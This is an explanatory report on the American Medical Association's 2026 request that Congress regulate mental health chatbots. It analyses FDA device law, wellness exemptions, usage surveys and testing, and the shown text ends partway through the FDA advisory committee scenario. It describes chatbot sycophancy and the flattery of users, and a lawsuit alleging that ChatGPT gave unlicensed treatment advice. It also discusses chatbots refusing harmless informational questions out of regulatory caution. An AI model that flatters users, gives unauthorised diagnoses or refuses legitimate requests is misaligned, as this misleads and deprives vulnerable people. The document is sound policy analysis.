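# The American Medical Association's 2026 call for Congress to regulate mental health chatbots

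## What the AMA asked Congress to do, and why

On 22 April 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest organisation of physicians in the United States, asked Congress to regulate the AI chatbots that people use for mental health advice and support. Its chief executive, the physician John Whyte, made the request in letters to the co-chairs of the Senate Artificial Intelligence Caucus, the Congressional Artificial Intelligence Caucus and the Congressional Digital Health Caucus. Whyte wanted Congress to bar chatbots from diagnosis and treatment unless a regulator had reviewed them, and to require developers to build chatbots that recognise users at risk of suicide. The letters also covered advertising, privacy and the protection of children.

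The AMA is a professional association and a lobby with no regulatory power. In *AMA urges Congress to strengthen safeguards for AI chatbots*, its press release accompanying the letters, it says it convenes more than 190 state and specialty medical societies. An AMA survey found that 72% of physicians used AI in clinical practice in 2026, up from 48% a year earlier, according to Medical Economics' *AMA presses Congress for guardrails on AI chatbots* (2026).

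A caucus is an informal group of members of Congress who share an interest. Its members can hold briefings and sponsor bills, but committees, not caucuses, have jurisdiction over legislation and vote on whether to send bills to the full House or Senate. Whyte wrote to caucus members, who did not have to answer. Healthcare Dive reported that the letters went to the chairs of three congressional committees, which makes the request sound further along than it was.

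Tanya Albert Henry, in *AI chatbots and mental health*, summarised the requests for the AMA's own news site, and the trade press added details from the letters. Put together, they come to this:

| Subject | What the AMA asked Congress to do |
|---|---|
| Medical device boundary | Bar chatbots from diagnosing or treating mental health conditions without regulatory review; have the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clarify which tools it must review and which are general wellness products |
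| Monitoring | Require developers to track safety and performance after release and to report serious incidents |
| Disclosure | Make chatbots tell users that they are machines and whether any human oversees them; forbid them to pose as licensed clinicians; let the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) penalise deception |
| Crisis detection | Require chatbots to recognise suicidal thinking and risk of self-harm, refer the user to help at once and use de-escalating language |
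| Advertising | Discourage advertising in mental health chatbots and ban it for minors; label paid promotion; keep sponsors from influencing answers |
| Privacy | Limit the collection and retention of sensitive data; let users delete conversations; forbid sharing with advertisers and trackers; block connections to other accounts that the user has not approved |
| Minors | Set stricter standards for tools that children and adolescents use, including age-appropriate testing |

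The prohibition in the first row could be absolute or conditional. Henry describes a flat ban on diagnosis and treatment, and gives diagnosing anxiety or depression and recommending medication as examples. The press release adds the words "without appropriate regulatory review", and Healthcare Dive reports that the AMA wanted the FDA to review any chatbot that diagnoses or treats as a medical device. The prohibition was almost certainly meant to be conditional, which would make it something like a licensing requirement that a developer with good enough evidence could meet.

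Whyte named emotional dependence as a serious risk, but the AMA's summaries of the letters contain no separate rule against it. The closest request is for de-escalating language, which Medical Economics describes as an alternative to drawing vulnerable users deeper into conversation. Whyte was more direct some weeks later, in a column from the first week of June. *Millions use chatbots for mental health. Accountability can’t wait* called for systems that "de-escalate, not deepen, emotional dependency".

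### How chatbots answer, and the three kinds people use

One of the first chatbots, ELIZA, imitated a psychotherapist. According to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Chatbots as Companions* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, ELIZA appeared in 1966, picked out keywords in what the user typed and returned scripted replies. These were often repetitive or incoherent, but ELIZA's programmer had written the script and so could inspect every rule that produced a reply.

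Modern chatbots run on a large language model, and nobody writes their replies in advance. Developers first train the model on huge amounts of text, from which it learns to predict the next word. When a user sends a message, the model receives the conversation so far, usually with hidden instructions from the company. It calculates how probable each possible next word is (strictly, each next fragment of a word), selects one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the reply is complete. The same question can therefore get different replies. Many chatbots also fetch web pages and add them to the text the model works from.

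After a chatbot's first training and before its release, developers usually train it further, using people's judgements of sample replies to steer it towards the kind of reply that people prefer. This makes chatbots much more useful, but it also helps to explain sycophancy, their tendency to agree with users and flatter them, since people often prefer to hear that they are right. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts audits and research for Congress, lists reward signals among the settings that companies would have to adjust to reduce sycophancy. The agency also warns, in its *Science & Tech Spotlight* of 20 November 2026, that chatbots can generate confident-sounding replies that are wrong or overlook the user's circumstances, and that they lack a clinician's judgement.

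A language model uses the same calculation to produce a recipe and to reply to someone who writes that life is not worth living. Unless the company has added a separate safeguard, nothing marks the shift from one conversation to the other. This makes chatbots difficult to regulate, and the AMA based its case for new law on it. According to Medical Economics, the AMA argued that regulators wrote the existing frameworks for static products and traditional medical devices, while generative AI can move from casual talk to something close to therapy within a single session. It added that a simple disclaimer should not be enough to escape review.

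For the purposes of the AMA's request, a mental health chatbot is any chatbot that someone uses for mental health support. People use three kinds this way. General-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, handle any subject. Companion chatbots, such as Replika and Character.AI, simulate an ongoing personal relationship. Purpose-built chatbots, such as Wysa, are designed for mental health support, and may teach users about a condition, lead a breathing exercise or offer support between therapy appointments. According to the GAO, developers of purpose-built chatbots say they train them on mental health data and therapeutic techniques. As of November 2026, the FDA had authorised no purpose-built chatbot for mental health care.

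General-purpose chatbots probably account for most of this use, because they account for most chatbot use overall. In *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center survey report, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) found that 44% of US adults use ChatGPT and 24% use Gemini, against 3% for Character.AI. They did not ask which chatbot people turn to when they are distressed, so the inference is uncertain. Still, a law that covered only products sold for mental health would very likely miss most of the conversations that worry the AMA. The AMA drafted some of its requests with this in mind. Henry reports that the crisis detection rule would apply to "all chatbots", and the privacy rules to any chatbot that people could reasonably use for mental health support. The advertising rules are narrower, at least for adults. They concern chatbots that offer mental health support, which may or may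 not include general-purpose ones.

### How many people use them

Published estimates range from a tenth to half of the population, mostly because researchers surveyed different groups and asked different questions.

The best-known figures concern young people and come from two surveys by a team led by Ryan McBain of RAND, a research institute. *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Bozick and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,058 people aged 12 to 21 in February and March 2025 and found that 13.1% had sought "advice or help" from generative AI when feeling sad, angry or nervous. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) put a similar question to 1,009 people of the same ages in November 2025, and 19.2% said yes, which corresponds to about 8.2 million people. Whyte's June column opens with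 an imagined 15-year-old typing to a chatbot at two in the morning, and cites the second survey for the claim that one in five young people do something similar.

The second paper describes the change as an increase of almost half in a year, which deserves some caution. It dates the earlier survey to 2024, but the earlier paper gives February and March 2025, so the real interval is eight or nine months. The team also changed the wording, adding "stressed" to the list of feelings and Character.AI and Meta AI to the examples of chatbots. Either change could have increased the number of people counted. Both surveys counted anyone who had done this even once.

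The surveys also asked how often users sought such advice. In the first, 65.5% did so at least monthly; in the second, 42.8% did. Multiplying each figure by the share of young people who used chatbots this way at all gives about 8.6% of everyone aged 12 to 21 in early 2025 and about 8.2% in late 2025. By these estimates, monthly use did not grow, and the whole increase was among people who sought advice less than once a month. The groups of users were fairly small, so the surveys could have missed a modest rise or fall, but they do not suggest that regular use grew by half in a year. Even so, many young people, about one in twelve, were asking a chatbot for this kind of help every month.

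The two good national estimates for adults disagree. KFF (2026), a health policy research group, found that 16% of adults had used AI in the past year for information or advice about their mental health. Gottfried and colleagues at Pew found that 10% ever use chatbots "for emotional support or advice", which is 20% of chatbot users. Timing cannot explain the difference, because Pew surveyed 5,119 adults from 17 to 23 February 2026 and KFF began its survey of 1,343 adults on 24 February.

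KFF and Pew asked about different things. KFF's question covers anyone who looks up the symptoms of depression or compares treatments, even if they aren't seeking emotional support. KFF also asked about particular uses, and 9% of adults said they had talked through personal mental health concerns with an AI tool as they might with a companion, which is nearly the same as Pew's figure. So roughly one in ten adults confides in a chatbot, and one in six uses AI for mental health in some way, including to look up information.

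Age explains most of the remaining difference. KFF's figure rises to 28% among adults under 30, while Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* puts the share for the same age group at about 20%. McBain and colleagues found 24.1% among those aged 18 to 21 in their later survey. The three groups asked different questions, but their figures for young adults all fall between about 20% and 28%.

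The psychiatrist Marlynn Wei (2025) gave Congress much higher figures in written testimony for a House hearing, citing recent surveys as suggesting that about 25% to 50% of people were using large language models for mental health. In the national samples of adults, the share is well below 50%, and it reaches 25% only among young adults.

TechTarget's *AMA urges greater oversight of AI mental health chatbots* reported that 58% of Americans who used AI for mental health care did not follow up with a provider. That matches KFF's finding that 42% of people who had used AI for mental health later followed up with a mental health professional. The 58% is easily confused with another KFF result, that 58% of people with questions about physical health *did* go on to see a doctor or other provider. The mental health result is based on 234 people, with a margin of error of eight percentage points.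 Some of them had looked up a symptom or a coping technique and may have needed no appointment, and KFF's figures do not show how many would have seen a professional if the chatbot had not existed. The result is consistent with chatbots keeping people away from care, but equally with chatbots reaching people who would otherwise have had none.

Most users are satisfied. In the later youth survey, 91.7% called the advice somewhat or very helpful, and 85% of KFF's mental health users were at least somewhat satisfied with the answers. McBain and colleagues warn that these ratings may reflect flattery more than the quality of the advice, and a user's approval is weak evidence that a conversation helped. The researchers also found that 63.3% of young users had told nobody about it, so in most cases no parent or doctor could notice bad advice.

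The public as a whole is more sceptical than chatbot users. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 3,488 adults from June 2026. When asked about people who use chatbots for support with depression, 36% thought chatbots do more to hurt than to help them, and 17% thought the reverse. For loneliness, the figures were 39% and 19%. Adults under 30 use chatbots for emotional support more than any other age group, but they were more pessimistic about loneliness, with 49% thinking chatbots do more to hurt than to help. About three in ten adults were unsure.

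### The shortage of care, and the hearings

The AMA acknowledged why people use these products. In letters quoted at length in MedCity News' *AMA Calls on Congress to Improve Safeguards for AI Mental Health Chatbots*, it wrote that patients "persistently struggle to access mental health care" because they cannot find it or pay for it. The American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025) attributes the problem to a shortage of providers, especially in rural and poorer areas, and to a health care system that discourages providers from accepting insurance, so that many people with little or no coverage have nowhere to get care. Federal data for 2023, cited in the first paper by McBain and colleagues, show that 18% of adolescents aged 12 to 17 had a major depressive episode within a year, of whom 40% received no mental health care.

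KFF's poll links the shortage to chatbot use. Among uninsured adults, 30% had used AI for mental health advice in the past year, compared with 14% of insured adults. Insurance does not account for the whole difference, because uninsured people are younger on average and young people use AI more for everything. Among all those who had used AI for either physical or mental health, about a fifth said a major reason was that they could not afford to see a provider, and nearly as many said a major reason was that they had no regular provider or could not get an appointment. Among users under 30, the share giving this second reason was 38%.

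But the major reason people gave most often was wanting quick information or support (65%), and 36% said they were more comfortable looking into health matters privately. Having more therapists would not remove either motive. In the later youth survey, young people who had recently spoken to a physician about their mental health were *more* likely to have consulted a chatbot (27.7%, against 19.2% of all respondents), and the difference persisted after McBain and colleagues adjusted for age, sex and other characteristics. Perhaps people in more distress look for help from several sources at once. The typical user is not someone whom the health system has turned away, and many use a chatbot in addition to professional care.

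The AMA cited congressional hearings held in 2025 as the immediate grounds for action. At a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing on 16 September, parents described the suicides and self-harm of children who had confided in chatbots. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's Subcommittee on Oversight and Investigations held another hearing on 18 November, titled "Innovation with Integrity: Examining the Risks and Benefits of AI Chatbots". Wei's testimony was for this hearing. In a memo to its members beforehand, the subcommittee noted that many people use general-purpose chatbots for therapy and companionship, and that there was little data on how many users there are, particularly under 18, or how much time they spend using them (Subcommittee on Oversight and Investigations, 2025).

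According to MedCity News, Whyte drew three concerns from the 2025 hearings: emotional dependency, the "potential distortion of reality" through prolonged interaction with a chatbot, and the absence of consistent safety protocols. Testimony can show that chatbots have affected some people in the first two ways, but not how common this is. The third concern is much easier to check because it is about companies and the law.

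In its letters, the AMA also acknowledged that well-designed tools may widen access to evidence-based information, help identify mental health problems early, connect people with clinical services and ease staff shortages. Henry's summary limits this praise to "purpose-built" tools, which are probably not the ones most people are using. One of the benefits is also in tension with the AMA's own first request. In the column, Whyte credits AI with the potential to "identify early warning signs", but writes a few paragraphs later that a chatbot should not "diagnose or suggest conditions such as anxiety or depression". A chatbot that tells a user that weeks of poor sleep and low mood are worth mentioning to a doctor has arguably both identified warning signs and suggested a condition. Whether it is also a medical device depends on how federal law defines one.

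## When a chatbot counts as a medical device

Federal law defines a medical device by its purpose, which its maker largely decides. Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, an instrument, machine or similar article is a device if its maker intends it "for use in the diagnosis of disease or other conditions", or for the cure, mitigation, treatment or prevention of disease. Software can be a device, and depression and anxiety disorders count as conditions.

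If a chatbot counts as a medical device, its maker may have to register it with the FDA, meet standards for labelling and manufacturing quality, and report injuries, depending on the type of device. For many devices, the maker also needs marketing authorization from the FDA before selling the product. A chatbot that is not a device faces none of these requirements.

### Intended use and the exclusions of 2016

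An app that its maker advertises as a treatment for anxiety disorder is a device, but the same app is generally not one if the maker advertises it as a way to unwind after work. FDA regulations also allow the agency to infer a maker's intention from a product's design and the circumstances of its sale, but the maker's own claims are the easiest evidence to find and usually matter most.

In December 2016, Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which removed five categories of software function from the definition of a medical device. FDA staff explained the change in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), the transcript of a briefing for industry. Two of the categories are relevant to chatbots: software that supports clinical decisions and software that encourages a healthy lifestyle.

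The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) lists four criteria that decision support software must meet to fall outside the definition of a medical device. It must not analyse medical images or signals from tests and sensors. It must work from medical information, such as symptoms or clinical guidelines. It must make its recommendations to a health care professional and let that professional check the basis for them instead of relying on the software.

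A chatbot that advises the public does not meet the requirement about professionals. In the same guidance, dated 29 January 2026, the FDA states that software functions giving recommendations to patients or caregivers "meet the definition of a device". An official at the briefing said that a large language model might qualify for the exclusion if it let a professional review its reasoning properly. A chatbot could therefore avoid review under this exclusion if it were intended for psychiatrists, but not if it were intended for their patients.

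Read literally, the sentence about patients covers much of what people ask ChatGPT. But the FDA also promises to treat software for patients consistently with its other policies, including its general wellness policy, which most mental health apps rely on to avoid regulation as medical devices.

### The wellness policy of January 2026

Under the Cures Act, software is not a medical device if its maker intends it for "maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle" and it is unrelated to diagnosing, preventing or treating a disease. The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), which replaced a 2019 version on 6 January, explains how the agency applies this exclusion. The FDA does not intend to examine a product if its maker means it only for general wellness and it poses a low risk to safety.

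Wellness claims can concern matters such as stress, relaxation, sleep or self-esteem. They can also mention some chronic conditions, if the maker uses wording such as "may help living well with" the condition and experts generally accept the link between lifestyle and the condition. The FDA names the AMA among the organisations whose official statements can support such a link. One of the agency's examples is software that records sleep, work and exercise, which "may help living well with anxiety". A claim that a product "helps treat an anxiety disorder" is outside the policy, so a few words in an app store description can determine whether a product counts as a wellness product or a medical device.

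The January revision was mostly about wearables. *FDA’s Recent Updates to General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Policies*, a commentary by the law firm Honigman, reports that the FDA had been in a dispute with the company WHOOP over a wrist strap sold for wellness. Under the revised policy, a wearable that estimates blood pressure can count as a wellness product if the maker validates the readings and avoids medical uses.

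The FDA does not mention chatbots in the policy, but one passage could affect them greatly. The agency writes that a product is not a wellness product if its "labeling, advertising, user interface, or functionality" includes references to specific diseases or guidance meant to direct treatment. "Functionality" refers to what a product does, regardless of what its maker claims, which is close to the test the AMA wants.

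However, the passage probably does not apply to chatbots. It appears among the rules for sensors, and if it covered every product, it would contradict the FDA's own example about living well with anxiety, which names a condition and still qualifies. *FDA issues revised guidance on general wellness products* (2026), from another law firm, Covington, also warns that the revision contains "a few ambiguities" that could make it hard to apply.

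The exclusion that Congress wrote for wellness software contains no test of risk. If a chatbot's purpose is unrelated to disease, the statute puts it outside the definition of a medical device however dangerous it is, and the FDA cannot change a statute. The FDA does require low risk, but only as a condition of its own enforcement policy. A product fails that requirement if its technology could endanger users without specific controls. The FDA's examples are lasers and radiation, and it could presumably add software that talks to suicidal people, but doing so would not bring an excluded chatbot under the device rules. This limit on the FDA's power is probably the best legal reason for the AMA to have written to Congress rather than petitioning the agency.

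### How a disclaimer keeps a chatbot out of review

A company that wants to avoid review can simply describe its chatbot as a tool for wellness, companionship or general knowledge, and add a notice that the chatbot does not diagnose or give medical advice. The FDA tolerates such notices. Under its wellness policy, for example, it accepts a wearable for elite athletes that displays haemoglobin and lactate levels and whose maker disclaims any use in diagnosis.

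In a November 2025 briefing for its digital health advisory committee, the FDA acknowledged that most commercial mental health apps reach the public as consumer wellness products, without its review or authorization. The following month, scholars from Stanford, the University of Texas at Austin and Carnegie Mellon sent the agency a comment, published by Stanford's AI institute (Stanford HAI, 2025). They described a "legal gray zone" in which wellness marketing and disclaimers let chatbots avoid regulatory oversight, and noted that anyone could build an app and sell it as an AI therapist.

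General-purpose chatbots are harder to classify because their makers may truthfully say they don't intend to offer therapy, even if millions of people use the products that way. Data & Society's *Comment to the FDA on Generative AI-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* argues that everyday use of chatbots for emotional support complicates the traditional idea of intended use. Personas, which are instructions that tell a general-purpose model to play a role, complicate it further. The Stanford group's examples include a "Trauma Therapist" on Character.AI. When one person writes the persona and a company supplies the model, it is not obvious under the law whose intention counts.

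Whyte wrote in letters excerpted on the AMA's website that regulatory status "should be based on the function of the technology" and not "solely" on marketing claims (AMA, 2026). The AMA wants to close a loophole for companies that say their products have no medical purpose, according to *AMA urges Congress to regulate chatbot use in mental health care* (2026), a digest of press coverage.

The word "solely" means that marketing would still count. A chatbot advertised as a cure for depression would presumably still be a device, even if it performed no medical function. A product could also come under review because of what it does, despite a disclaimer.

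### One conversation under both tests

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot she has slept badly for six weeks. It suggests a fixed bedtime, less caffeine and a breathing exercise. She adds that she no longer enjoys anything and feels worthless, and the chatbot replies, "You have depression." She asks what to do, and it recommends an antidepressant and a starting dose.

| The chatbot's reply | Intended use: general-purpose chatbot with a disclaimer | Intended use: purpose-built chatbot sold for wellness | Function: either chatbot |
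|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep tips | Not a device | Not a device | Not a device |
| "You have depression" | Probably not a device | Probably a device | Device |
| Advice on medication | Probably not a device, but harder to defend | Very probably a device | Device |

Under the intended-use test, the maker's purpose determines whether a chatbot is a medical device. The chatbot's replies are only evidence of that purpose. If a company sells a purpose-built chatbot as a treatment for depression, the chatbot is a device before anyone uses it.

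If a company sells a chatbot for stress and sleep, offering sleep tips fits that stated use, but diagnosing users does not. A company that designs a chatbot for distressed people and lets it name disorders will struggle to argue that it never intended diagnosis. The maker of a general-purpose chatbot has a much stronger case because it can point to its disclaimer and the thousands of other subjects the chatbot covers. Its chatbot might fall outside the definition of a medical device even if it gives advice on medication. The FDA could cite its guidance on recommendations to patients, but that guidance is not binding, and the agency would still have to show that the maker intended the chatbot to give such advice.

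Under the AMA's test, both products become devices when they tell the woman that she has depression, regardless of the difference between them. This reply and the advice on medication are both clear cases, since they match the examples in Henry's summary of what the AMA wants to forbid.

This test is easier to apply to a conversation than to a product, because a language model's replies vary. It might name a disorder to one user and only suggest seeing a doctor to another with the same symptoms. If a chatbot named a disorder in one out of every thousand conversations about low mood, it would make a thousand diagnoses in a million such conversations. A regulator would have to decide whether that made diagnosis one of the chatbot's functions. A workable law would need a threshold, but the AMA's summaries of the letters don't include one.

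The FDA would also have to decide what to review. It has a separate policy for assessing the medical part of a product that combines medical and non-medical functions. That policy works well enough for an app with a sleep diary and a depression questionnaire. But a general-purpose language model has no separate component that diagnoses, so the FDA might have to examine the whole model to assess one thing it does.

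CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (2026) describes a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT violated California law by advising a man on treatment for his mental health struggles. Because the claim rests on state law, the court may not need to decide whether ChatGPT is a medical device. Such lawsuits could discourage companies from letting chatbots recommend treatment, but only after somebody has been hurt.

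### An absolute or a conditional ban

Whyte almost certainly meant the conditional ban in the American Medical Association (AMA) press release, not the absolute ban in Henry's summary. According to Medical Economics, FDA review begins when a tool counts as a medical device. The AMA also asked for a new framework to ensure that AI in health care is safe and effective, and the FDA would not need one here if Congress had banned all the products it covered.

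Congress could still draft a bill from either version. For now, the two would have almost the same effect, because the FDA has not authorised any chatbot for mental health care. Either bill would outlaw every chatbot that diagnoses or treats mental health conditions from the day it took effect, unless Congress added a transition period. The AMA's summaries do not mention one.

The two versions of the ban would differ later. Under a conditional ban, a developer could run clinical trials, apply to the FDA and sell the product if it passed. Under an absolute ban, no evidence would be enough, even for a chatbot that worked under a psychiatrist's supervision. Developers would have little reason to run trials and more reason to call their products wellness tools. An absolute ban would be simpler to enforce, because a court would have to consider only what the chatbot did and not how well it worked.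 That benefit seems too small to justify ruling out a treatment that might one day work.

The conditional ban nearly repeats existing law, because a company that openly sells software to diagnose or treat depression generally already needs the FDA's permission. The ban would add little unless Congress also told the FDA to judge products by what they do. Whyte's sentence about marketing claims is therefore arguably a bigger request than the ban that made the headlines.

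The FDA's record on autism diagnostic aids gives some idea of what a chatbot would face in review. According to Moen's *can a chatbot diagnose you?* (2026), an article for the app company Veisund, the agency's public list of AI devices included six aids for diagnosing autism in children by September 2026. None is a chatbot, and all are for clinicians. One, from the company Cognoa, compares a score with fixed thresholds and reports a positive result, a negative result or none. In its main study of 425 children, it gave no result for 68%. Among the rest, it correctly identified 98% of the children with autism and 79% of those without. A chatbot that gave no answer to two thirds of its users would seem broken by current standards, but a developer may have to accept a similar rate to get a diagnostic tool through review.

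### What happened to Woebot

The GAO confirmed that no chatbots had been authorised in a short report to Congress on 20 November 2026 (GAO-27-109184). Two companies have advertised that their purpose-built chatbots received an FDA designation for accelerated review, but the GAO cautions that this does not guarantee authorisation. A year earlier, Michelle Tarver, the director of the FDA's device centre, had told the advisory committee that the agency had authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices. None used generative AI for a mental health condition, according to the FDA summary of the meeting.

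These figures may mean that no chatbot has been good enough, that few companies have applied because they can sell without review, or that review costs too much. Woebot is the best-known case supporting the last explanation.

Woebot was a purpose-built chatbot that led users through conversations based on cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to notice and change unhelpful patterns of thought. It launched on Facebook Messenger in 2017. In 2021 its maker, Woebot Health, received a "breakthrough" designation from the FDA for a separate product for postpartum depression, according to HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025). The company withdrew its consumer app on 30 June 2025. Its founder, Alison Darcy, told Aguilar (2025), a reporter for the health news site STAT, that it did so because meeting the FDA's requirements for marketing authorization was costly and difficult.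 Darcy said this was already a problem before the company began working out how to add generative AI.

Darcy's account is first-hand, but founders have an obvious reason to blame a regulator when a product fails, and the published accounts do not show how much of the company's trouble was commercial. The law did not force Woebot off the market. The consumer app had been available for eight years without FDA review, and the company stated in promotional material, which appears in the Digital Medicine Society's *Woebot Case Study*, that the FDA had not evaluated, cleared or approved its products for adults, adolescents and new mothers. The company wanted authorization but found it too expensive, while competitors that were content to sell wellness products did not have to pay for it.

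If the AMA's proposal led Congress to require review for every chatbot that treats depression, careful companies would no longer be at a disadvantage to careless ones. But review would cost just as much as before, and the large developers of general-purpose chatbots could most easily afford it. Small firms that specialise in mental health might disappear first. To keep purpose-built tools on the market, Congress would probably have to make review cheaper as well as compulsory, and the AMA's call for a "risk-based" framework leaves room for that.

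### The objection from access

More than half of US counties have no psychiatric services, and the country meets only 27.2% of its estimated need for mental health care, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care*. People in those counties may have no alternative to a chatbot. Grando and Solomonides (2026), in *AI Chatbots for Mental Health*, a briefing for a policy meeting of the American Medical Informatics Association, list low-cost support on demand and fewer barriers of stigma and distance among the advantages of chatbots for people with mild to moderate symptoms.

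In the letters quoted by MedCity News, the AMA answers that good tools should "complement, not replace" clinicians. It can also point out that the ban covers diagnosis and treatment, but not listening, breathing exercises or general information. This answers much of the objection, but someone without a doctor may still benefit from being told that six weeks of misery and broken sleep look like depression, which is common and treatable. A chatbot that said this would come close to diagnosing, and its maker might decide not to risk it.

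How much people would lose depends on how good the diagnoses and treatments are. The American Psychological Association found no consensus, in its health advisory, that these chatbots have the abilities needed to provide mental health care, diagnosis or, in most cases, even advice. A study summarised by Medical Economics tested 21 leading models on 29 standardised patient cases. The models reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time, but more than 80% of the time they failed to adequately list the other conditions that might explain the symptoms.

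The cases were not specifically psychiatric, but that weakness matters in psychiatry. Low mood can come from thyroid disease or bipolar disorder, and antidepressants can make bipolar disorder worse. The FDA's advisory committee had raised the same concern in November 2025, when the agency asked it about a hypothetical product that would diagnose and treat depression without a clinician. According to the official summary, quoted by Moen, AI systems "cannot reliably perform" the tasks of ruling out other conditions, judging severity and detecting suicidality. That judgement is now a year old, which is a long time for this technology.

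Some developers have come to agree that the danger is too great. Joe Braidwood, co-founder of the purpose-built chatbot Yara AI, closed it in late 2025 because he thought AI became "dangerous" once a person in crisis reached out, according to Behavioral Health Business' *AI Mental Health App Shuts Down, Citing Safety Concerns* (2025). His argument concerns the most vulnerable users, while the argument for access is strongest for people with milder problems. A rule that exempted mild cases would be difficult to write because a chatbot cannot easily tell in advance which kind of user it is talking to.

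The Stanford group, by contrast, argues that regulators should aim to reduce harm, because people will keep using language models for mental health support whatever the rules. If that is right, a ban would move some of them to products with fewer safeguards.

### The interests of physicians

Whyte's organisation, the AMA, represents the people whose work chatbots might replace. It describes itself as "the physicians' powerful ally" and regularly opposes other professions that move into medicine. The web page with its chatbot press release also advertised an article about its fight against optometrists in Wisconsin who perform eye surgery. One of the AMA's requests also goes beyond safety. According to Henry's summary, it wants to forbid chatbots from claiming the same capabilities as a licensed clinician, with no exception for claims that a company could prove.

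This is a good reason to check the AMA's arguments, but it does not refute them. Groups without a medical practice to protect have reached similar conclusions. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy organisation, complained to the FDA's advisory committee about the many unregulated companion and wellness apps on the market. The committee itself was uneasy. *Medical groups make recommendations* (2025), from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reported that committee members were at times left speechless by the FDA's questions about a chatbot that could diagnose and treat major depression in children and adults.

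The economic motive is also weaker than it looks. The country has too few psychiatrists, so they are unlikely to run out of patients, and under a conditional ban the FDA, not the AMA, would decide which chatbots to allow. An absolute ban would serve the profession's interests much better, which is one more reason for Congress to reject one.

Public Citizen also argued in its testimony that the FDA had cleared other digital devices after limited review or despite emerging concerns, and that the agency's device centre had done little to regulate mental health products. If that criticism is fair, a chatbot could pass review and still be unsafe, and its users would trust it more because it had passed.

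### Information, treatment and refusals

If a single sentence could turn a general-purpose chatbot into an unauthorised medical device, its maker would have a strong reason to block similar sentences. The chatbot might then refuse to give a student the diagnostic criteria for depression, or to tell a patient whether alcohol is safe with a prescribed antidepressant. KFF's polling suggests that such refusals would affect many people, because a large share of those who use AI for mental health only want information or advice.

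According to Medical Economics, the AMA says review should begin when a chatbot's output functions as clinical care instead of general information. A list of the symptoms of depression is information, while "take 50 milligrams a day" is treatment. Chatbots make the distinction harder to draw because they adapt general information to the user. If someone asks for the symptoms of depression and then types "I have all of these", the exchange becomes a diagnostic interview, and it is hard to reply truthfully without commenting on that person's condition.

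The wellness policy contains one possible compromise, although the FDA wrote that provision for sensors. A wellness product can notify users that a professional evaluation may help if it does not name a disease or call their results abnormal. Under this rule, a chatbot could tell the woman who cannot sleep that her symptoms are worth discussing with a doctor, but it could not mention depression. This would be safer than a confident diagnosis but less useful to her, and she could still find depression listed as a possible cause with any search engine.

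The Stanford group would regulate chatbots by product rather than by individual sentence. It wants the law to make companies designate a separate "therapy" version of their chatbots, with stricter safety duties and closer government oversight. The ordinary version would then face much less pressure to refuse harmless questions, and the FDA would have a defined product to examine. However, people would have to switch versions. Many conversations about mental health begin with another subject, and someone who starts by asking about sleep may never open the therapy version. The proposal would work best if the ordinary chatbot recognised such conversations and transferred them, which is technically difficult.

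The FDA has not said when it would count a chatbot as a medical device. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on generative AI and asked for comments (Reuter, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on generative AI regulations*). Even with a clear definition, the agency would need a way to evaluate the chatbots that met it.

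## Testing before release and monitoring afterwards

The AMA wants regulators to review chatbots according to their risk, and developers to keep checking safety after release and report serious incidents. Makers of many medical devices are already subject to similar rules. Such rules suit chatbots poorly because a chatbot can give different answers to the same question and a company can change the underlying model at any time.

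### Testing software whose answers vary

Most medical software gives the same output for the same input. If an app adds up a patient's answers to a depression questionnaire, a tester can check the sum once and rely on it afterwards. A language model can reply safely to a message once and unsafely to the same message later, so testers can only estimate how often it fails.

Suppose a regulator wants to be 95% confident that a chatbot overlooks a plain statement of suicidal intent in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. If the true rate were exactly one in 1,000, the chance of getting through *n* independent test conversations without a miss would be 0.999 to the power of *n*. That chance falls to 5% when *n* is about 3,000. The chatbot would therefore have to get through some 3,000 test conversations without a single miss, or more if one or two misses turned up. (As a rule of thumb, no failures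 in *n* tests means that the true rate is probably below 3/*n*.)

Even a test with three thousand rewordings of one message would not fairly sample what distressed people type, and it would miss conversations that become dangerous only after dozens of turns. A company would also have to repeat the test whenever it changed the model. Clinicians could not read that much text for every update, which explains the interest in automated tests, including those in which a second language model grades the replies.

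Developers can also limit what the language model decides. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), an article by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, describes a product from UpDoc that the agency cleared in December 2025. The product's language model conducts the conversation, but a fixed protocol determines the clinical steps, under a clinician's supervision. Psychotherapy is much harder to divide this way because the conversation is itself the treatment.

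### What the FDA's advisers recommended

The FDA took these problems to its Digital Health Advisory Committee on 6 November 2025. The chair, Ami Bhatt, said at the start that the meeting would concern medical devices rather than widely available AI tools, so the committee's advice does not directly cover the chatbots most people use.

The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) describes an imaginary product that the agency built its questions around. In this scenario, a patient with major depressive disorder has become tearful under stress and keeps refusing therapy, but will try software. A doctor prescribes a chatbot, built on a large language model, that imitates a therapist. The product is for adults aged 22 and over who are not in therapy, to use at home on their own. The FDA asked about its benefits and risks, the evidence needed before sale, how to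 monitor it afterwards and what information to include on its label for users.

The agency then made the product more independent in stages. In the next version, people diagnosed with depression could buy it without a prescription. The version after that would diagnose and treat depression by itself in people no clinician had assessed, and the last would do the same for several conditions related to sadness. The FDA also asked how the committee's answers to the original questions would change for patients aged 21 or younger.

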